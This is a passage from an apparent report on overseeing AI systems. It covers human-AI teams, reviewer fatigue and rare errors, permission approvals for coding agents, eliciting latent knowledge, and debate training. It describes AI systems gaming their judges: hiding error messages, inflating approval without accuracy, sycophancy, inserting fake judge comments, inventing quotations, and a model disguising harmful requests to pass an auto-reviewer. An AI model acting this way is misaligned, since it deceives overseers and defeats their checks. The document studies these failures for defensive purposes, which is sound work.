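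The result of combining people with an AI depended on which was more accurate alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task may be better at telling when to ignore the AI. If so, people will be worst at judging when to ignore a model that outperforms them, which is when developers most need their judgement. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

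Newer AI has not changed the overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers generative AI and almost entirely different studies, also finds that AI helps people but that the two together do not beat the better of the two alone. In medicine, *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. However, doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that pessimism about combining people and AI comes from paying too little attention to how people learn. Practice with feedback may well help, but overseers can get feedback only on questions whose answers somebody knows.

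Overall scores are also a poor measure of independence. A team can score below the AI and still catch many of its errors, or score above it and catch very few. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) described how researchers at Google DeepMind look separately at cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. A gain in the overall score can hide that, in the cases where the model is wrong, people do worse than they would have unaided.

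### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind's raters judged whether sentences written by its Gemini models were accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided raters.

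The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where at most 62% agreed, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Using the raters' vote for those sentences and the fact-checker for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then tried nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. Showing only search results and quotations worked best. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, individual raters who saw this evidence were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% without it. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy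 did not improve significantly.

A majority vote of raters who saw the evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain probably came from practice, since the researchers had invited back people from earlier rounds. In a later round, individual raters without help were right 83% of the time on the full set, up from 75%. Seeing the evidence no longer helped raters in that round, and seeing everything, including the verdict and the confidence, made them less accurate.

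Sending people only the uncertain cases also leaves many errors unchecked. The fact-checker's accuracy figures imply about 236 errors, of which about 111 were in the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 or so were in sentences where it was fairly confident, and no person reviewed them. The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

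*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with less encouraging results. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether a model was lying and whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Groups of three unaided raters were right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. But on 12.7% of the questions people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of them to trust would have reached 78%. People's errors also overlapped less with those of Sonnet and a Gemini model than the two models' errors overlapped with each other, so a person's second opinion was more informative than another model's.

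Much of this advantage disappeared when people had help. Some raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and without being told how confident it was in them. Others worked through smaller questions that Gemini had already mostly answered.

| Kind of help | Right overall | Right when the helping model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Three suggested answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
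| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected about two-fifths fewer of the model's errors. The researchers did not treat these as randomised comparisons, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. On a lie-detection test, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Across 260 set-ups, choosing between human and model answers afterwards scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, even with the best method for each set-up.

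Developers can also ask for the overseer's judgement before showing the model's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods known to reduce over-reliance. Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants did something similar by asking the model for individual facts before asking for its answer, so that a false answer would not influence them. A debate can hide the model's preference by having two copies argue opposite sides, and debates have moved some people away from false starting beliefs. But the written cases for both verdicts that Jain and colleagues showed raters neither helped nor misled them. The raters had twice as much text to read, and may have ignored it.

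Hiding the answer works best for short questions that a person can attempt alone. An overseer judging an essay or a research plan has to read it. Even when developers can hide the answer, the overseer may guess it. *Confirmation bias* gives the example of an evaluator deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned. The evaluator already knows what the model will say, may have seen it be right about many other things, and may work for a company that hopes the claim is true.

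## Enough attention and time for each judgement

An overseer who is able to judge an answer correctly may still misjudge it when tired, or when given thirty seconds for a judgement that needs ten minutes. Whether overseers have enough attention depends on how many judgements a scheme needs, how much work each one takes, and how far accuracy falls as the workload grows. A scheme that needs fewer judgements leaves more time for each, but each one then matters more.

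### How few judgements a debate can need

In the prime-counting debate, the judge had to check only one number after forty rounds. *Debate is efficient with your time* defines a general measure of how little a judge must check, called debate query complexity. Let f be a yes-or-no question about an input of n bits. Two debaters write a transcript of any length, and a verifier, who stands in for the judge, reads q bits of the input and transcript before giving a verdict. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest q that lets the honest debater force the right verdict whatever the opponent does.

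Suppose a circuit of m logic gates computes f. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If her final answer is false, at least one output doesn't follow from that gate's inputs, and Bob points to it. The verifier reads Bob's pointer, which takes log<sub>2</sub> m bits, and then three more bits, for the gate's output and its two inputs. If Alice was honest, Bob can only point to a gate that turns out to be correct. Therefore

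$$\mathrm{DQC}(f) \le \log_2 m + 3$$

This comes to 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion. The main theorem covers every problem that debate can decide efficiently:

$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : \mathrm{DQC}(f) \le O(\log n)\}$$

The left side is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with n, given some fixed advice for each input length. On the right, O(log n) means at most some constant times log n. Debate can't do much better than this, because any f that depends on every bit of a million-bit input needs at least about 20 inspections.

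The theorem assumes that every inspection returns the correct bit. It also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob always finds the faulty gate. The paper leaves open how the count changes when some inspections are questions about human values.

Of the 23 bits, 20 only tell the verifier where to look. A person could follow the pointer without effort, so their main contribution is one judgement about one gate, which decides the debate. If the judge errs at random on 5% of such steps, the wrong side wins about 5% of the time. A systematic error can make the wrong side win far more often, since a dishonest debater will steer the debate towards it.

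A developer who needs only one judgement per debate can have eleven people spend an hour each on the disputed step to guard against random lapses. But training takes many debates, and a hundred thousand of them still require a hundred thousand judgements, from people or from a model of them.

### Minutes per judgement

Checking one gate takes seconds, while checking a research plan may take days. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found that experts in English breast screening spend a median of 36 seconds on each woman's mammograms. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers online took about 20 minutes per question and were still right only about 73% of the time. Ten thousand judgements take 100 hours at 36 seconds each and more than 3,300 hours at 20 minutes each, which is over a year and a half of full-time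 work for one person.

More time doesn't always help. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether giving raters more time to reflect improves training enough to make up for the smaller number of ratings they produce. According to the agenda, people should ideally decide quickly when a choice is either very easy or very hard, since more thought changes little in either case.

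How much time a judgement takes also depends on what the overseer is shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files. In 31 of them, the agent had asked for approval with an uninformative prompt. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. To see the danger, the user would have to read the script itself, which could turn a two-second decision into a ten-minute one.

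### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a person who approves or rejects the actions of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software. Let ℓ be the number of actions the person has reviewed so far. The chance that they judge the next one correctly is

$$r(\ell) = \max(r_{\min},\ 1 - \text{slope}\cdot\max(0,\ \ell - C))$$

The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, each review lowers their reliability by a fixed amount until it reaches a floor, r<sub>min</sub>. With C = 50, a drop of 0.02 per review and a floor of 0.2, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews, is 60% reliable on the 70th, and is 20% reliable from the 90th onwards. Average reliability is about 76% over 100 reviews and 48% over 200.

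Suppose 20 dangerous actions are spread evenly among 200. A reviewer who sees all 200 catches about 10 of the dangerous ones. If a filter sends the reviewer only 100 actions, including 16 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches about 12. So sending the reviewer fewer actions can be safer, but only with a good filter. A random 100 would include about 10 dangerous actions, and the reviewer would catch 7 or 8. In this example, the filter has to pass on at least 13 of the 20 dangerous actions to be worth using.

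Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, most of which a language model had scored for risk. With C = 50, the share of dangerous actions that got through was lowest, at 22%, when the reviewer saw the riskiest 72% of all actions. It was 39% when the reviewer saw every action. With C = 10, the lowest share was 56%, and 69% got through when the reviewer saw every action.

This is a simulation by an independent researcher, not a study of people. As Turan says, the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue. About two-thirds of the 125 actions needed checking, far more than in ordinary work. We would need other evidence to know whether real overseers behave like this.

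### Long sessions

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. After about half an hour, they missed more of the jumps. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have found it in many laboratory tasks. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes two explanations. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, or they may start to demand more evidence before they report one. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, some researchers think the second accounts for much of the decline. That would be better for developers, because a tired overseer could still tell good answers from bad ones and could report the difference if asked for a degree of confidence.

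Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, whereas an answer stays on the screen until the judge has finished with it. Mammograms also stay in view while they are being read. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women. The experts' rate of detecting cancer did not change across 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also became faster, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. However, a Norwegian study of about 610,000 women found a small decline in detections, about 5% over the first 100 cases.

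These experts had years of training and chose their own pace and breaks. They can also often spot a problem in an image at a glance, which nobody can do with a ten-page argument. Their results are good evidence against a universal curve like Turan's, but weaker evidence that hurried raters paid per comparison would keep judging well through 200 answers.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original laboratory experiment on this effect, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

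In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether working radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening, where about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

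*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons and found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, but don't reliably get worse at telling targets from other things. Professionals showed the effect about as strongly as novices. Small studies tended to report the largest effects, so the true effect is probably smaller than the average.

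The hospital result doesn't fit this explanation perfectly. The radiologists raised false alarms on 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. On the usual assumptions, if they had only become more reluctant to report cancer, the clinic rate should have been about 10%. The difference may be chance, since there were only 50 healthy cases, or the clinic may have differed from the laboratory in more than how rare cancer was.

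The effect suggests that people giving feedback will miss more errors as AI systems improve. A rater who has read 200 good answers in a row expects the next one to be good too. Debate partly avoids this. If the debaters must defend opposite answers and take the true side equally often, every debate contains a false answer, and the judge has no reason to suspect one side more than the other at the start. This protection weakens late in training if Alice picks her answer first, because valid objections from Bob then become rare and easier to miss.

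### Alerts and approvals

Medical software often interrupts doctors with reminders and warnings, many of which are irrelevant. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked at how 112 clinicians responded to over a million reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But clinicians with more visits a year were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

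These are correlations, and a doctor who dismisses a reminder may be right to do so. Still, they suggest that clutter around a single decision does more harm than having many decisions to make. A debate judge who weighs 37 claims at once may therefore do worse than one who decides 37 short debates.

The newest evidence comes from people who approve the actions of AI agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything, though plans give people more to disagree with.

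Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked only 13.6% of these commands. They blocked about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

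Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when making the classifier the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous request at random. If it didn't, testers who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Even if the result is accurate, the decline from 17% to 5% is much smaller than the gap between 17% and a fresh reviewer's perfect score in Turan's model. Most of these failures happened before anyone had much time to get tired.

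*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides similar evidence from a study of 113 people without a software background. Those who had to review every action saw only 18, including 7 that went beyond what they had asked for, and still let through about 40% of those 7. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then faced only about 11 requests on average, but about 60% of the excessive actions got through, mostly because people approved them when asked. Fewer interruptions did not make people more careful, though the groups differed in other ways too.

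Some users stop requiring approval for each action. Of the 290 reports of file damage, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble, which is a reasonable way to use limited attention if they notice it in time.

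Approving actions interrupts people who want to get on with something else, while a rater's job is to judge answers. A user who stops reading clicks "approve", so the error always goes the same way, whereas a rater who stops reading two answers shown in random order may choose either, which only adds random error. The danger for training is a hurried rater who consistently prefers the longer or more confident answer.

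### Getting more from limited attention

The simplest remedy is to rotate reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving them between tasks, and between versions of a task with and without AI help. In Turan's model, four people who each review 50 actions make no mistakes, while one person who reviews all 200 gets fewer than half right. This assumes that a break restores accuracy and that the developer can find four people with the same expertise. In English breast screening, reviewers did not find more cancers after breaks, and their false alarms went back up.

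A developer can instead review a random sample and give each item plenty of time. This works well for estimating how often a system errs, and for training, where the system has no information about which answers people will check. It is a poor method when a single missed error would be a disaster. If one answer in a thousand is dangerous, a sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the developer would have to check about 3,000 answers, and a reviewer would still have to recognise the dangerous one.

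Planting known errors deals with rarity more directly. Airports already do this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, with a T in 10% of displays. They found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays that contained a T and pointed it out after each response. Many other remedies have failed to remove the effect of rarity, including forced delays and showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at.

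In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues planted two kinds of target in different proportions. People improved most on the kind they saw most often, so a developer who trains overseers with planted errors has to predict what the real ones will look like. An overseer who practises on wrong dates and false quotations may get better at finding those but not at finding a subtle flaw in an argument. The share of planted errors that overseers catch is still a useful measure of how attentive they are, at least to errors of that kind.

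Splitting the work means each judgement takes less time and attention, but there are more judgements to make. It also works only if the flaw is visible in at least one piece, which depends on how the argument fits together. Having two people judge the same item doesn't require this, but it doubles the work, and experiments have given mixed results on whether a second person reduces the effect of rarity.

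OpenAI and Anthropic both now offer a mode in which a model decides which of a coding agent's actions a person needs to see. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. In a typical set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no approval. A second model reviewed the other 720 and rejected 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of these, so only 3 reached a person, who would otherwise have had to decide on all 720. These requests are also much more likely to be real problems, so the person is looking for something less rare.

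This assumes that the filtering model catches the errors that matter, since a person can't correct what they never see. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent did more than it should. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases, often because it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. If a filter passes on 83% of dangerous actions to a person who catches 90% of those, together they catch 75%. That is far better than Anthropic's testers managed, but no amount of care by the person could raise it above 83%. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their reviewer doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model can make a harmful request look harmless.

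A developer could have people check some of what the filter lets through. Suppose OpenAI's reviewer was right about all 7 rejections and catches about 90% of dangerous actions. Then the 713 actions it approved probably include at most one dangerous one. A person spending 36 seconds on each would need about seven hours to check them all, and would be looking for something much rarer than the cancers that radiologists missed 30% of the time. UK AISI's list of open research problems includes how an auditor can catch rare failures in a stream of work that is nearly all fine.

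## Enough knowledge to tell a true answer from a believable one

Even an honest and attentive judge who studies everything available will miss some errors, because they lack the fact that would expose them. Training on this judge's verdicts rewards the answer the judge believes, which is the true answer only on questions the judge knows enough to get right.

A system with more information than its judge may be able to work out both the true answer and the one the judge will believe. Suppose a model has been trained on the maintenance records of a hundred tram networks, and the city official judging it has read none of them. If the official firmly believes that trams are cheap to maintain and the records show otherwise, the model gets a higher reward by agreeing with the official.

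### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem through an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video they would rate highest. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and feed the camera a picture of it. In both videos the diamond looks safe, so people rate them equally.

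The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, or it could not have predicted the video. To get at that information, the developers add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases where people are confident about what happened. This training could produce a direct translator, which puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, or a human simulator, which answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

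| What happened | What the person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the room | Safe | "Safe", rewarded | "Safe", rewarded |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | "Gone", rewarded | "Gone", rewarded |
| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily with the camera | Gone | "Gone", rewarded | "Gone", rewarded |
| A thief takes it and tampers undetectably | Safe | "Gone", penalised | "Safe", rewarded |

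The first three rows can't separate the two reporters. The fourth does, but it favours the wrong one, because the camera has fooled the person who supplies the label. Suppose there are N training cases, the person is wrong in a share e of them, and a reporter earns one point whenever it matches the label. Then

$$\text{direct translator} = (1-e)N, \qquad \text{human simulator} = N$$

With 100,000 cases and an error rate of 0.1%, the simulator finishes 100 points ahead. If the person never errs, the two tie, and the reward favors neither. Asking the system whether it is honest doesn't help because, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out, a model that calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe will answer yes.

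When the scores tie, the outcome depends on which reporter the learning procedure finds more easily. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible at first sight that the direct translator is easier to find, since the predictor has already inferred what happened. But the translation may be complicated if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours.

If the learning procedure does favour the translator, training can tolerate a few wrong labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a reporter that needs only 10,000 examples could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. They think one error in a billion might be achievable with enough care. The developer would penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, and would have an AI critic point out how that person might be mistaken. The developer would also recheck or discard the few examples with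 the most influence on the reporter. People who spent 20 minutes checking GPT-4's answers online were wrong about a quarter of the time, far above either rate. But they had to answer every question, whereas the developer's labellers could skip any they were unsure of.

Developers could also get labels from someone who knows more than the judge. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then record what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get many of these cases wrong. One that simulates the best-informed observer possible would do much better, because it would check for every software flaw the operator might have used, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Sandwiching experiments have the same limit, since their experts can't mark an error that no expert would notice.

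Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses two worlds with identical videos, one with a safe diamond and one with a hacked camera. A human simulator has to answer the same way in both, so the developer could reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is happening. But an answer can vary with the facts and still be false, so sensitivity doesn't guarantee honesty. The centre's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the same example and tries to distinguish predictions of a safe diamond from predictions of a tampered camera by how the model arrives at them.

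### Wrong labels that cancel out

Neural networks can learn from data in which most labels are wrong, which seems to make the simulator's 100-point lead much less worrying. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a network to read handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The network still read 91% of new digits correctly.

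The network can still learn because the correct label remains the most common. If a picture of a 3 has one clean label and 100 random ones, about 10 of the random labels will be right by chance. The correct label then appears about 11 times, and each of the nine wrong digits appears about 10 times. With enough data the network can detect that small lead, but the amount it needs rises quickly as the proportion of random labels grows. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels (22,000 labels in total) with 10 random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 clean labels (510,000 in total) with 50.

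Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others. The network still performed well as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any wrong one, and did worse when the most common wrong label was equally common. The same condition separated Ana's random errors from Ben's systematic ones.

Even the uneven noise in these experiments was easier for a network to overcome than human error. A wrong label could depend on which digit the picture showed, but not on the picture itself. Suppose instead that raters nearly always labelled a 3 with a nearly closed loop as an 8. Most 3s would still be labelled correctly, but nearly every label on those pictures would be wrong. A good network would learn the raters' rule, and more data would only make it follow the rule more exactly. People's mistakes about trams or medicine also often depend on what makes the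 particular case misleading.

The objection has some force, because a pattern of errors harms training only if the model can learn it. A model that is poor at predicting its raters may treat their odd mistakes as noise and learn the simpler truth. This protection weakens as models get better at predicting people. Rolnick and colleagues also assume that nobody chose the wrong labels to do damage, whereas a system trained to win approval will tend to produce the answers that its judge gets wrong.

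### Judges who see only part of what happened

A judge may understand a subject perfectly well and still not see enough of the system's work. Users rate a chatbot's answers, for instance, without seeing the web pages it read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training from human feedback does in this situation. Let s be everything that happened, G(s) its true value to the judge, and o the part the judge sees. The judge has a belief B(s | o) about what happened, and scores what they see by its expected value:

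$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

Standard training then maximises G<sub>obs</sub> instead of G. Lang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong, each measured against a policy that is truly the best:

- In deceptive inflation, the system makes the judge overestimate its work by more on average, and so earns a higher score.
- In overjustification, the system makes the judge underestimate its work by less, but at a cost that leaves the work itself worth less.

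Lang and colleagues prove that if training picks a policy that gets the highest possible score from the judge but isn't truly best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that scores lower. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge, that feedback is unlimited, and that the judge compares expected values as the Bradley–Terry model describes. They consider the last assumption optimistic, so real judges could do worse.

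Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. With some made-up numbers, suppose an attempt succeeds half the time and success is worth 6 points. A failure with an error message is worth −4, and a hidden failure −5, because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. A hidden failure leaves an empty log, but so does never trying, which is worth 0. If the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log hides a failure, they score it at −1. An assistant that shows its errors is worth 1 point on average, and the judge's scores average the same. An assistant that hides them is worth only 0.5 on average, but the judge's scores average 2.5. To remove this advantage, the judge would have to be at least 80% sure that an empty log hides a failure.

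A judge's suspicion can also cause problems. Suppose another program installs silently when all goes well, which is worth 6 points, while installing it with a long, tedious log is worth 4. If the judge thinks there is less than a two-thirds chance that an empty log means success, the tedious version scores higher, and the assistant learns to give the user too much detail. A question-answerer might similarly pad its answers with citations and caveats to reassure a distrustful judge.

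The problem would disappear if the judge reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system tends to behave, since they could then correct for whatever it hides. Developers could also try to model the judge's beliefs and allow for them in training. Lang and colleagues found in simulations that this led to the best policy in three of four cases where standard training had failed. This approach can't always work, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Developers can therefore infer from the judge's choices only an average of how much the judge values those two outcomes, and a system could match every choice yet still assign a high value to hiding errors.

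### An experiment with human judges, and its critics

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Judges had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program and judges had ten minutes to test it. Training made people approve the models' work more often but barely changed how often it was correct.

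| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, model of judges on the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, model of general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model made up more convincing statistics and stopped contradicting itself. Contradictions were one of the clues that had helped people catch GPT-3.5's errors. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a judge wrote.

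In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the code. It had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. In the set-up that used general chat preferences, they fixed both faults and switched to a newer language model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

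Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human judges, so they haven't disproved the effect on people. According to them, Wen and colleagues consider the missing information a realistic feature of human evaluation. But the table above is a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary training. The two sets of results are consistent, because a reward model that has never seen the story can only reward arguments for sounding right, and once it had the story, training made the answers more accurate. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on their users' reactions.

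### Telling people what they already think

The best-documented case of a believable but false answer is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with people's opinions or tells them what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites 2025 studies that found it in medical conversations, exchanges that reinforced delusions, and theorem proving. It also cites evidence that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after training on human feedback, possibly because raters prefer answers that affirm their views.

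A mild preference among raters can be enough. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting far from its original behaviour. If the penalty has strength β, the policy that does best under reward r is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose raters who hold a false opinion prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them 62% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeable answer then scores about 0.5 points higher. If the language model agreed 20% of the time before training and the penalty's strength, β, is 0.25, training multiplies the odds that it agrees by e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, so it then agrees about 65% of the time. A stronger penalty would reduce this effect, but the model would also learn less from the raters' good judgements.

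Models also defer to one another. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), language models revised their answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, after seeing other models' answers. A separate model rated how strongly each revised answer endorsed a particular wrong answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.14 when models saw no other answers and 0.33 when all the others were wrong. The average rose by almost the same amount on harder exam questions. When only some of the other answers were wrong, the TruthfulQA average was 0.18, so seeing even some correct answers seems to prevent most of the increase. This is encouraging for debate, where the judge should always hear from an opponent.

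### Training debaters against a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent protects a judge during training. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces the human judge with a language model. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

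In the baseline, Alice writes a solution, the judge gives eight separate verdicts on whether her final answer is right, and her reward is the share in her favour. In the debate, Bob reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge decides, and his reward is the remaining share. The same model plays both Alice and Bob and learns from both roles.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, a clear sign of judge hacking. She learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert fake comments from the judge or Bob. These fake comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations grew more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

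With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with an answer key. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

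The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, as developers do when they train models on human feedback. Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the baseline, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

Debate worked only because the researchers restricted Bob. In early experiments without a length limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues conclude that hacking the judge is probably "the default result from training with debate" unless the rules restrict the players. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped Bob from taking over, although at 150 words he used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated.

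But with a word limit, Bob can't always say enough. A judge may need several paragraphs to understand a subtle error, so a critic with 100 words will do better by pointing out a simple one. If the only flaw is subtle, the limit helps Alice. The right limit probably also depends on the judge and the subject, and a developer without an answer key would have trouble finding it.

Kenton and colleagues report that, in a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) also found that debate training made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and judge hacking got worse. They suspect that the problems were too easy for the model, which led Wells and colleagues to limit its reasoning artificially.

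Kenton and colleagues also weakened their own judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then learned to bluff, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and accusing her of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice was allowed to reply, she became nearly as accurate as she had been under the stronger judge without a reply. Her replies still used poor tactics, including capital letters and accusations, but the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics.

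### Debate as a source of labels

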